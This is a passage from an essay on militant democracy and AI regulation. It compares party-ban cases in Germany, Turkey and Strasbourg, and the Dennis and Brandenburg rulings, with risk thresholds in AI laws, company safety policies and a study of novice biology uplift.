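A restriction on political uses of AI would also affect people who aren't manipulating anyone. According to *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), generative AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper by drafting laws and helping organisers mobilise support, but it also enables "hyper-personalized persuasion." A broad ban would probably hurt small groups most, since established parties can pay consultants instead.

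Militant democracy applies most directly to AI misuse that aims at seizing or entrenching power. Criminal law already forbids armed coups, but it does not cover incumbents who entrench themselves legally, as Fidesz did in Hungary. To restrict that, a state needs an account of what democracy requires, one that explains why a president may use AI to write better leaflets but not to track opposition organisers. In *Prof. Allen*, an interview by the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS), the Harvard philosopher Danielle Allen complains that public debate dwells on misinformation and overlooks AI's capacity to restructure political authority. Party bans are an awkward model for this danger because governments normally use them against challengers. The people best placed to seize power with AI are often those in government or in the leading AI companies, who would also help to write the rules.

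### When enforcement brings the problem back

An ordinary prohibition can still require unusual enforcement measures. A chatbot company's filter checks everyone's messages because nothing identifies a poisoner's account beforehand, whereas police do not search every house to prevent burglary. A chemical supplier who checks the buyers of a dangerous ingredient has a much easier task and disturbs only a few customers, who probably expect it.

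General monitoring can affect politics even when nobody intends it to. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of a collection of research, summarises a chapter by Longin and colleagues on how constant monitoring can weaken people's trust and their ability to take part openly. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) quotes a stronger warning from the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The assembly fears that states' use of mass surveillance and of "automated filtering of information amounting to censorship" may erode political freedom.

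The same problem also arises if officials can decide what people may ask an AI. A court can recognise when someone has made a nerve agent, but a filter has to work with topics and phrases that might come before the act, and somebody has to choose them. Suppose an interior ministry adds police radio systems to the list of blocked topics to protect infrastructure. Attackers ask about these systems, but so do journalists and people planning a demonstration. The law would still be aimed at cyberattacks, but the ministry would have gained some control over political activity.

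Publishing the list would expose this kind of abuse, but it would also show the poisoner which words to avoid. The usual demand for clear public rules is therefore difficult to meet in full. An independent body could perhaps inspect the list in confidence.

Governments have already used private companies' control over an everyday service against a protest. Simon recalls in *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI* that the Canadian prime minister ordered banks to freeze accounts linked to truckers' protests over a Covid vaccination mandate, without needing court orders. The banks had this power because people can hardly live without an account. People may come to depend on AI services in a similar way.

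### Netanel's proposal for social media

The most developed attempt to apply militant democracy to a technology is about social media. Netanel (2023), in *Applying Militant Democracy to Defend Against Social Media Harms*, builds it on premises that go roughly like this:

1. Social media companies damage democracy by amplifying hatred, disinformation and partisan anger, which keep users engaged.
2. A democracy may defend itself before its destruction is imminent.
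3. More speech does not always cure harmful speech, so it is not enough to object that a measure restricts some.
4. The state must also actively support equal and reasoned public debate. (Netanel takes this from thinkers such as Jürgen Habermas, who would add it to Loewenstein's narrower programme of suppression.)

Netanel adds that restrictions must be proportionate and narrowly target a palpable threat. He finds most of the duties he wants in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Platforms would have to remove speech that is already illegal offline, such as incitement to violence, once they knew about it, but would not have to search everybody's posts for it. (AI companies' filters already go further.) The largest platforms would have to assess every year how their services endanger elections and public debate, and reduce those dangers, for instance by giving trustworthy news more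 prominence. They would also have to let regulators and outside auditors check their work, and give users reasons for a removal and a way to contest it.

The number of removals would limit that last right. Netanel quotes figures from Robert Post, a trustee of the oversight board of Facebook's parent company, Meta. In the first quarter of 2022, Facebook alone removed about 152 million items and received about 2.6 million appeals, more than any court could hear. Netanel concludes that a disputed post should stay blocked, or become much less visible, until someone has resolved the objection, because a harmful post would otherwise spread before anyone ruled on it. A German party, by contrast, normally keeps its rights until the Constitutional Court has ruled against it.

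Netanel admits that social media threaten democracy in ways that are "more diffuse" than the hostile movements militant democrats originally had in mind. Many people who spread disinformation do not oppose democracy. Some are populists attacking an elite, some want to win an ordinary election, and some do it for money. He argues, however, that amplified lies and outrage endanger democracy whatever the motive.

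That may be true, but it drops a requirement that kept militant democracy within bounds, which is that a court banning a party must identify somebody who is trying to undermine democracy. Netanel would have regulators protect "civic discourse," though he cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek on the impossibility of measuring risks to anything so vague. Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, cut the principles it protects from eight to three.

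His first premise is also open to dispute. Netanel relies on a large review of research that found social media contribute significantly to polarisation and autocratic populism, but he grants that scholars disagree about how much. Bennett and Livingston, in *Platforms, Politics, and the Crisis of Democracy*, report that most scholars emphasise parties, leaders and institutions when explaining democratic decline, though they themselves think this work neglects technology. If parties cause most of the decline, strict duties on platforms would restrict some freedom and do little to protect democracy.

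Netanel discusses two American critics who raise free-speech objections. Daphne Keller argues that Congress cannot get around the limits on banning lawful speech by ordering platforms to make it less visible. Eric Goldman objects even to compulsory disclosure, because companies would change their editorial policies to please the regulators who check it. Goldman's point also matters outside American law, because an AI company that wants a regulator's goodwill may refuse more questions than the law requires, whether or not a chatbot's answers count as speech.

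Automatic filters also make mistakes. Netanel reports that researchers have accused platforms of wrongly blocking protests against police violence and videos documenting human rights violations. In a 2022 copyright case, the EU's highest court held that platforms can be required to install automatic filters only if the filters narrowly target identified material and leave lawful posts alone. A filter for nerve agent recipes might come close to meeting that standard, but a filter for political manipulation could hardly do so, because the same sentence may be a lie, a joke or an honest mistake.

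In *The State of (Militant) Democracy*, Kuo (2026) raises the broadest objection, that lawyers are applying the concept to almost everything. They have used it for disinformation rules in Taiwan, platform regulation in the United States, the attempt to keep Donald Trump off the ballot, and Brazilian judges' investigations of fake news. Courts could assess much of this under the ordinary proportionality test, which includes checking whether a milder measure would work. Kuo worries that once judges believe democracy is at stake, they will examine restrictions less strictly and accept weaker reasons for them.

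The most serious objection for AI is probably that a government could describe almost any restriction as a defence of democracy. If the ordinary case for blocking nerve agent recipes is already good enough, calling the block militant democracy only gives the government an excuse to restrict more.

Netanel answers critics of militant democracy only briefly. He says that independent courts and agencies can check abuse, and that European countries with militant features score higher than the United States on three indices of democracy and freedom. He accepts that many other things could explain the scores. The scores are evidence against the idea that militant powers always ruin a democracy, but they are poor evidence about platform duties, because the EU adopted the Digital Services Act only in October 2022 and the indices cover the years around that date.

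Kerschnitzki (2025), in *Social Media, Populism, and Militant Democracy*, also argues for changing American free-speech law, although Haupt (2025) notes that militant democracy had won little acceptance in the United States in the past. Huq (2023), in *Militant Democracy Comes to the Metaverse?*, is more cautious. He compares platforms to parties because democracy needs both and both can threaten it, but he expects the old party cases to supply useful questions but not a ready list of measures. His comparison would also suit a chatbot that voters use to learn about candidates, but not a model that designs proteins, which can be dangerous without playing any part in democratic life.

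### Two writers on AI itself

Simon connects militant democracy with AI directly, but is mostly concerned with how governments use AI. Simon sees a parallel between AI and fascism or communism, although AI appears to have no ideology, because it can interfere with the democratic process from within, often without citizens noticing. The officials who might regulate AI also have free access to it. Simon fears that a state that invokes militant democracy to justify using AI will end up imposing a single set of values instead of letting citizens work out their differences through politics.

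The warning about regulators is sound and applies to anyone who controls a filter. The parallel with totalitarianism is too broad, because Simon treats any digital meddling with the natural democratic process as a threat, which could include an online opinion poll. Simon also suggests that democracy may not need the rule of law as we know it, but independent courts are one of the main protections against the abuses Simon describes.

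In *Can AI Save Democracy?*, the Polish political scientist Wordliczek (2026) thinks Loewenstein's militant democracy was no better than the threat it was meant to counter. He proposes AI as another way to help democracy, which he calls "cyberocracy." His examples include vTaiwan, a platform for public consultation, and an avatar that translates German municipal information into sign language. He argues that AI tools are neither democratic nor antidemocratic by design. They work well in functioning democracies, he says, but dictators use them to strengthen their own authority.

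Wordliczek lists these projects without measuring what they achieved, and he leaves surveillance to other researchers, so he hasn't shown that AI can replace militant democracy. A government that funded every project on his list might still have to decide how to respond to an election deepfake. But his examples do show that a poorly designed restriction could end projects like these.

### How a tool differs from a party

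An AI model cannot vote or stand for office, so withdrawing it violates no electoral right of its own. This makes a restriction easier to justify than a party ban. But the model's lawful users have interests too, and a popular model has far more users than a fringe party has members. Someone who loses one model can switch to another, much as a member of a banned party can join a different one. Switching doesn't help if the law removes the same ability from every model. Such a law would matter to few people if it covered instructions for making a nerve agent, but to many if it covered help with petitions.

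A party also has to make its aims public to win supporters. It publishes a programme and holds meetings, and a court can use these as evidence. An AI model has no programme, and its user may tell nobody what he wants, so discovering his purpose means looking at his private conversations. That intrusion is a reason for restraint, and especially for preferring measures that don't depend on knowing what each user intends.

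Private companies usually restrict dangerous AI uses before the government does. They can stop a dangerous request in seconds, and they cannot imprison anyone, so their restrictions are milder and their early action is easier to accept. But these restrictions are also harder to challenge. The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech binds only the government, as Netanel points out, so an American user whom a company excludes may have no constitutional complaint. Officials may also press a company to impose a restriction that they could not lawfully impose themselves.

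A party usually needs years to win power and has to do much of its work in public, so judges have time to hear its case, whereas a pathogen can kill people before a court can act. This difference supports letting an AI company block a request for help with a pathogen first and reviewing the decision afterwards. If the company was wrong, a biology student has probably lost a few days. Netanel uses a similar argument about speed for social media posts, but it is weaker there. If a platform removes a campaigner's lawful post two days before an election, the campaigner cannot get those days back, and courts can seldom repair the result.

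A government can lift a party ban if the danger passes, but a company cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. That favours caution before release and restraint in banning the model afterwards, because a ban would mostly stop people who obey the law, and enforcing it against the others could mean searching private computers. Officials who want to prevent a release therefore have to judge the danger before the public has used the model, when they have the least evidence of what people will do with it.

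## How serious and how likely a danger must be

Courts deciding whether to ban a party also have to judge a danger before it materializes, because a ban is supposed to come before the coup or the cancelled election. The threshold of danger is how grave, how likely and how near a threat must be before a restriction is lawful. Some courts have required only hostile aims, while others have required that violence be imminent. German and American courts have both changed the threshold they apply.

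### Germany, from hostile aims to a chance of success

The Basic Law lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that "seeks" to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. The word "seeks" raises the question of whether the Court can ban a party that has no hope of succeeding.

When the Federal Constitutional Court (1952) ruled on the Socialist Reich Party (SRP), it hardly needed to ask how serious or likely the danger was. The party had about 35,000 members, and most of its leaders were former Nazis who had not changed their views. The court heard evidence for ten days. Letters from the party's offices showed that a Nazi past and continuing Nazi convictions were enough to qualify someone for a post, and the leader wrote that he wanted to organise the party on the principles of an officer corps. The published programme was cautious and ambiguous, so the judges relied on what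 leaders and followers said and did. They dissolved the party, confiscated its assets and removed its members from the federal and state parliaments.

They also explained why a democracy should not wait for something worse. They argued that a modern revolution consists of many hostile acts that look fairly insignificant one by one, and whose purpose is clear only when they are considered together. If so, there may never be a moment when the danger visibly becomes serious.

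The Communist Party of Germany (KPD) was a harder case because it was failing. It had won 5.7 percent of the vote in the first West German election, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Communists banned!*, but it lost support during the case, which lasted almost five years. By the time of the verdict it held seats only in the state parliaments of Bremen and Lower Saxony. The communists argued that overthrowing the state was a distant goal and out of the question for the present. According to *Nachfolgeorganisationen von SRP und KPD nach den Verbotsurteilen des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2013), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the judges answered that the goal was decisive regardless of its timing, and they banned the party.

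When the Federal Constitutional Court (1956) announced its verdict, it added that only the government, not the judges, could weigh whether requesting a ban was politically wise. So the government that had requested the ban was also the only body that could consider whether the country needed it.

The communists complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which rejected the case in 1957 without assessing how dangerous they were. Molier and Rijpkema (2018), in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, explain that the Commission relied on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which stops people from invoking the Convention's rights in order to destroy them. Anyone the article covers cannot use those rights to challenge a ban.

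There is a decent case for the 1956 rule, because judges can read a party's programme but are poor at forecasting elections. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and was the largest party in parliament four years later, so a court that considered its chances in 1928 would probably not have banned it. But nearly all tiny parties stay tiny. A rule that applies to all of them takes away many people's rights to stop the rare one that grows, whether or not a ban protects anybody.

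The court abandoned the rule in 2017, when it ruled on a request from the upper house of parliament to ban the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD). The judges found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, that this violated human dignity, and that the party worked systematically towards it, but they unanimously refused to ban it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) require "specific and weighty indications" that the party's efforts could at least possibly succeed, which the court called potentiality.

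To apply this test, a court looks at the party's membership, money, organisation and capacity to campaign, its election results, allies and seats, and its methods. Violence counts heavily, and so does an "atmosphere of fear" that keeps people out of politics, even if it exists only in one region and nobody commits a crime.

The NPD did badly on nearly all of this. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) reports that the party had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and that in more than fifty years it had never established itself permanently in a state parliament. Other parties refused to form coalitions with it. It had come to dominate only the tiny village of Jamel. The judges accepted that its supporters sometimes frightened people, but left that to the police and the criminal courts.

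Potentiality is a low threshold. The judges expressly refused to wait until a party's success was probable, because the drafters wrote the party ban with the rise of the Nazis in mind. Backes (2019), in *Banning political parties in a democratic constitutional state*, concludes that the judges raised the threshold only moderately. He also thinks the new test amounts to a proportionality test, although the court denies it. Alternative for Germany would easily meet the threshold, so a case against it would depend on its aims and conduct.

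Under this test, a court that waits for a party to become dangerous may find that it has also become too big to ban safely. Molier and Rijpkema imagine an antidemocratic party with 15 of 100 seats and no prospect of joining a government. Its chance of ending democracy is small, which is a reason to wait. But it already has many followers who might resist a ban or turn to violence, which is a reason to have acted sooner.

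### Strasbourg and the Welfare Party

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg met such a party in Refah Partisi, the Turkish Welfare Party. Refah had more seats than any other party and led a coalition government from June 1996 to June 1997. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 for acting against the secular state, and the Strasbourg court upheld the ban in February 2003. It asked three questions, which the legal database Lexploria sets out in its extract from the case:

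- Was there plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent"?
- Could the court attribute the acts and statements of leaders and members to the party as a whole?
- Did those acts and statements give a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy?

On imminence, the judges cited Refah's real chance of carrying out its programme. Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey* mentions a 1997 opinion poll projecting that the party might win 67 percent of the vote at the next general election. On attribution, the judges held Refah responsible for speeches by its chairman and members of parliament, whom it had not disowned in time. On the last question, they found that these speeches pointed to separate legal systems for different religious communities, to Islamic law, and to a possible use of force.

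The judges would not blame Turkey for acting too early or too late. An earlier ban might have come before the danger was real, but waiting for Refah to take full power and bring bills to parliament might have put civil peace at risk. A ban is therefore lawful only during a fairly narrow period, and national authorities have some latitude in deciding when that period begins.

Three of the seven judges dissented when a smaller chamber of the court first heard the case in 2001. They saw nothing undemocratic in Refah's constitution or programme, and no convincing evidence that it had taken steps towards the aims its opponents attributed to it, even while it was in government. The majority had relied heavily on statements by individual politicians, some made years earlier. Under the court's test, the evidence that a party is dangerous also grows as more citizens choose it. This is true of any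 test based partly on a party's chance of success, including Germany's, and it makes a strict standard of proof about the party's aims all the more important.

Courts have also interpreted "sufficiently imminent" flexibly. The Strasbourg court upheld Spain's ban on Batasuna, a Basque party, because of its support for terrorism, without relying on its size or influence. The German judges cited this case to argue that their potentiality test meets the European standard, but Molier and Rijpkema think Strasbourg would probably have found a ban on the NPD premature.

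Hogan (2022), in *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II*, compares three thresholds for banning a party: a danger that judges presume from the party's aims, a potential danger, and an imminent one. He rejects presumption as arbitrary because it excludes people who threaten nobody. He thinks the choice between the other two depends on the country. The more speculative the danger a court may act on, the more easily a majority can use the ban against its rivals. Hogan thinks Germany can use the potential danger test because its law protects a narrow list of principles and its judges are well insulated from politicians. Where the law is vaguer or the courts are weaker, he considers the imminent danger test safer, even though it lets some dangerous parties grow.

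### Hand's formula

American judges addressed the same problem in free speech cases. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors had to show only that the defendants intended a revolution as soon as circumstances allowed, not that they had attempted one. Nearly all received five years in prison.

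Under an older test, the government could punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger." The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that Learned Hand, the appeals judge who heard the case, asked how long a government that has discovered a conspiracy must wait before acting. He answered that courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies as much restriction of speech as is needed to avoid the danger. The lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951) adopted this formula, and the court upheld the convictions by six votes to two.

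Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who wrote the opinion, applied the formula rather oddly. He reasoned that the communists' chance of success did not matter, because even a doomed uprising does harm. But a doomed uprising is much less grave than the end of constitutional government. Vinson seems to have combined the gravity of a successful revolution with the likelihood of an attempted one, which makes the danger look greater than if he had used the gravity and likelihood of the same event.

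Vinson's evidence was also thin. The Supreme Court had agreed in advance not to review whether the evidence supported the verdict. The trial judge had ruled the danger sufficient as a matter of law, so the jury never considered it. Vinson relied on the Communist Party's discipline and secrecy, but also on uprisings in other countries and tense relations with the Soviet Union, neither of which the defendants controlled. Fornieri notes in *Dennis v. United States* that the dissenters, Hugo Black and William Douglas, warned against trading essential liberty for temporary safety in a panic.

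The court effectively replaced the *Dennis* formula in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Since then, a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The court did not formally overrule *Dennis*, but prosecutors could hardly win the same case today, because the communist leaders were waiting for the right moment to act. Under *Brandenburg*, the seriousness of a danger no longer makes up for its remoteness.

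### Ten expected deaths

Hand's formula is still worth working through, because people who argue about AI often reason in the same way. Multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, and the result is the expected number of deaths. These figures are invented:

- A 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths gives 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 expected deaths.
- A 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths gives 100 ÷ 10 = 10 expected deaths.

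By this measure, both dangers justify the same loss of freedom. This usefully corrects the habit of ignoring anything unlikely, but the evidence for the two probabilities is very different. If a danger is estimated to have a 1-in-10 chance of causing a disaster each year, a few decades of records will show roughly whether the estimate is right. Nobody can check a 1-in-100,000 estimate that way, so it usually rests on a model or somebody's judgement.

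Suppose an official believes that a new AI system has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people. That makes 80 expected deaths, eight times as many as in either example above. If the real chance is 1 in 10 billion, the figure drops to 0.8. No experiment could tell these two probabilities apart, yet the case for a restriction is a hundred times stronger under the first.

The same trick works for any restriction. Let *C* be the burden the restriction imposes, measured in the same units as the harm, and let *p* be the probability of the disaster, which must be above zero. The restriction then looks justified whenever the imagined harm is greater than *C* ÷ *p*. An official who cannot show that a disaster is likely can therefore make the restriction look justified by describing a worse disaster. The world's population limits the number of deaths the official can claim, but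 counting future generations removes that limit.

Opponents of a restriction can make the same kind of argument. They can say that a system for monitoring everyone's AI use has a tiny chance of producing a permanent world dictatorship, and multiply that chance by the same eight billion people. The calculation then can't settle the dispute, because it favors whichever side imagines the worse disaster.

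Part of the remedy is already in Hand's wording, which covers only the restriction needed to avoid the danger. If a filter would stop one attack in ten, it reduces 10 expected deaths to 9, so its supporters may claim credit for saving only one life. The rest of the remedy has to come from a rule on evidence. Germany's potentiality test is a good model because it separates the gravity of a danger from its probability, which Hand multiplied together. The danger does not have to be probable, but the test requires specific and weighty indications that it is possible. An AI regulator could likewise require test results, past incidents or a demonstrated route to the harm before multiplying gravity by probability.

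Such a rule has its own bias, because a new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. Indirect evidence helps. The German judges could count members and seats, so they did not need to see an attempted coup. A laboratory can likewise use harmless substitutes to test whether a model helps people with the separate steps of making a weapon, before anyone makes one.

### When waiting is too late

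Waiting until harm is imminent, as *Brandenburg* requires for speech, could be too late for AI controls meant to prevent the release of a pathogen. Louis Brandeis, the justice whose reasoning lies behind that rule, argued in 1927 that more speech is the remedy for bad speech if there is time for discussion. This is a good reason to wait when someone makes an inflammatory speech, but discussion cannot stop a pathogen, and infected people may have travelled widely before a doctor recognises the disease. American law already treats practical help differently from advocacy. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, despite the publisher's free speech defence.

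An open-weight model is an even clearer example, because nobody can recall it once it is released. No harm is imminent at that point, but there will be no better opportunity to prevent it. For dangers like these, it seems more sensible to ask whether this is the last chance for a measure to work than to ask how soon the harm will come. Vinson made the same argument in *Dennis* when he refused to make the government wait "until the catalyst is added."

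People should be cautious about the argument that a restriction is the last chance to prevent a harm, because almost any early step can look like that last chance, from selling a chip to publishing a scientific paper. The communists in *Dennis* went to prison on this reasoning, although the police would have had many later opportunities to stop an uprising. The argument is sound only where later measures would fail, and whoever relies on it should have to show that they would. This is fairly easy to show for a released model, but much harder for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can add a filter or withdraw the model later.

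### The thresholds in AI rules

Legislators and companies have mostly avoided probabilities. The table compares two legislative texts with two company policies in their 2025 versions.

| Rule | How grave | How likely | What evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute | The developer's own assessment, under a framework it must publish |
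| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | An "unreasonable risk" | The developer's own tests, with records for the state to inspect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The model could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | The company's tests and expert judgement |
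| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophe, with no number | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | The company's tests, which must rule the capability out |

The New York bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the act similar to California's. A vague threshold does little harm when a law mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents. To ban a release using the same terms, a legislature would need to define "material" or "unreasonable" much more precisely and specify who must prove that a risk meets the definition.

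California's definition also addresses something like the attribution question in the Refah case. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so a developer is not responsible for a danger that already exists without AI. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is easy to verify and requires no evidence of danger, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the finished model can do.

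The company thresholds measure the danger more directly. Like the German court's list of members, money and seats, they concern the means available. But the court examined one party, whose aims it knew, whereas an AI company tests a tool that millions of strangers will use. A capability test shows how much a model could help an attacker. The companies have much less evidence about how many attackers there are.

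Developers have also reversed the burden of proof that protected the NPD, which kept its rights because nobody could show that it might succeed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent two months later. This reversal is reasonable as long as the result is a filter on a company's own product. It would be much less reasonable as a rule for banning models, because no developer can prove that a model will never help anyone do serious harm.

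Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested practical laboratory work by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together represented the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

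Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference of about one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

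Hand's formula shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people try to cause an epidemic, that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success without AI, and that a success would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, it would add 400 expected deaths. At the top of the range it would add 1,620, and at the bottom it would prevent 260. Even this range is only a rough guide, because a laboratory exercise is not an attack. One of the better experiments available therefore does not establish whether these models increased the danger, though it is evidence against the claim that they had turned novices into competent virologists.

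The trial ran from June to August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The German judges could look back on half a century of NPD election results and expect the next few years to be similar. Evidence about an AI model may be out of date within months, and showing that one model is harmless does little to show that the next one will be. A threshold that depends on evidence therefore requires new tests for each major model.

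## Who may ask for a restriction and who decides

The people who know most about a danger often have something to gain from a restriction. In most of the party bans Loewenstein surveyed in 1937, the government both accused the party and dissolved it. Even the Czechoslovak tribunal he admired heard a party's case only after the government had acted. West Germany reversed the order, so a court has to rule before anyone may dissolve a party.

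### How Germany bans a party

The Basic Law and the Federal Constitutional Court Act lay down the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The federal government, the Bundestag (the elected parliament) or the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) applies to the Federal Constitutional Court. Nobody else may, except that a state government can apply against a party that exists only in its own state.
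2. The court sends the application to the party for a reply. The judges then decide whether the evidence justifies a full case, and can reject the application at this stage.
3. The judges hear both sides and examine the evidence. They can order searches and seizures.
4. Eight judges normally vote. A ban needs two thirds of them, which means six. They can also confine it to one independently organised part of the party.

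The party normally keeps its rights until the judges rule. It can campaign, sit in parliament and collect public money, and no ministry may treat it as unlawful. Ordinary associations get less protection, because an interior minister bans them first and they then have to sue. Both kinds of case can take years, so a dangerous party can remain active for that long and a harmless association can remain banned.

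Every applicant is a politician or a body of politicians, so those who ask for a ban compete with the party for votes. The Basic Law allows this because a court decides the case. But applicants also choose the judges, since the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the court. A candidate needs two thirds of the votes, so the government usually has to agree on one with part of the opposition. Judges serve a single term of twelve years, so they cannot seek reappointment.

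### Six votes out of eleven

In Turkey, a prosecutor applies to have a party closed. In March 2008 Abdurrahman Yalçınkaya, the chief prosecutor at the highest appeals court, asked the Constitutional Court to close the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had won 47 percent of the vote the previous July. He accused it of undermining the secular state, partly because it had tried to let women wear headscarves at universities. He also asked the court to bar 71 people from party politics for five years, including Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and President Abdullah Gül.

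Ten of the eleven judges agreed that the AKP had become a centre of anti-secular activity. Six voted to close it, four preferred to cut its public funding, and one voted to dismiss the case. Closure needed seven votes, under a three-fifths rule that parliament had added to the constitution in 2001. The AKP therefore lost half of a year's state funding and went on governing. Under a simple majority rule, one court would have removed the government that almost half the voters had chosen. (Refah, the Welfare Party, had lost by nine votes to two in 1998, so the rule would not have saved it.)

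Erdoğan's governments later jailed journalists and opposition politicians and concentrated power in the presidency. This may make the six judges look farsighted, although Yalçınkaya's charge against the AKP was about a different danger, the threat to secularism. Closing the party might not have stopped Erdoğan, since the AKP's founders came out of a party that the court closed in 2001.

A supermajority rule makes wrongful bans rarer but also lets dangerous parties survive more often, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose each of eight judges has a 30 percent chance of wrongly voting to ban a harmless party. The court would ban it about 6 percent of the time if five votes were enough, and about 1 percent of the time if six were required. Now suppose the party is dangerous, and each judge has a 70 percent chance of correctly voting to ban it. The court would ban it 81 percent of the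 time with a five-vote rule, but only 55 percent with a six-vote rule. This calculation assumes that the judges err independently, but real judges talk to each other and live through the same crises. A supermajority gives much less protection against a fear they all share.

Yalçınkaya was not running for office, so the AKP could not call him a competitor, but nobody who answered to the voters had considered whether the case was wise. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticised Turkey in 2009 for making it too easy to start such cases. The following year the AKP proposed that the prosecutor should need parliament's permission, and the amendment narrowly failed. Requiring permission would have made someone politically responsible for each case, but it would also have let the parties in parliament veto cases against themselves.

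### The case against the AfD

German politicians are deciding whether to start a case against Alternative for Germany (AfD), which holds about a quarter of the seats in the Bundestag.

In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, announced that it had reclassified the AfD from a suspected case to a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. The agency's reasons appear in *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), a press release from the Verwaltungsgericht Köln, the administrative court in Cologne. The agency argued chiefly that the AfD defines the German people by ethnic descent. It said the party uses this idea to disparage whole groups, especially migrants and Muslims, and so violates their human dignity.

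The AfD sued three days later, and the agency suspended the label within about a week. On 26 February 2026 the Cologne court largely granted the party's urgent request. The agency may not treat the AfD as confirmed extremist or publicly call it that until the court decides the main case. The hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will im März über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln*. The party has done less well in the states. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* reports that the Lower Saxony branch lost an urgent appeal against a similar upgrade in October.

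The intelligence service answers to the interior minister and made its announcement four days before a new federal government took office, so the AfD could plausibly suspect a political motive. The agency cannot dispel that suspicion by repeating its findings, but a court outside the ministry can test them. The Cologne court has so far kept the agency from acting on its own conclusions about a rival of the minister's party.

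Neither classification is a step towards a ban. The Constitutional Court makes its own findings and must also consider whether the party could succeed, which is hardly in doubt for the AfD. Lawyers disagree about the other requirements. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a group of experts rated the chances of an application as good after analysing the AfD's programmes, its motions in parliament and statements by its officials. In August at least 1,051 lawyers demanded that politicians start proceedings immediately, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). A month later Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the attempt politically unwise and said a ban had no chance, according to ntv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026). The experts had a large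 body of evidence, but unlike in court, the AfD did not get to answer it. The lawyers' signatures add little evidence, because lawyers who oppose a ban or are unsure had no reason to sign.

Papier spoke just after an election that had changed the debate. On 6 September the AfD won 43.8 percent of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, where the domestic intelligence service has classified the party's branch as extremist since 2023. On 8 December the state parliament elected Ulrich Siegmund as premier. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) describes him as the first politician from a far-right party to lead a German state since the Second World War. The AfD holds 39 of the 83 seats, but Siegmund won 44 votes in the second secret ballot, so at least five members of other parties must have voted for him.

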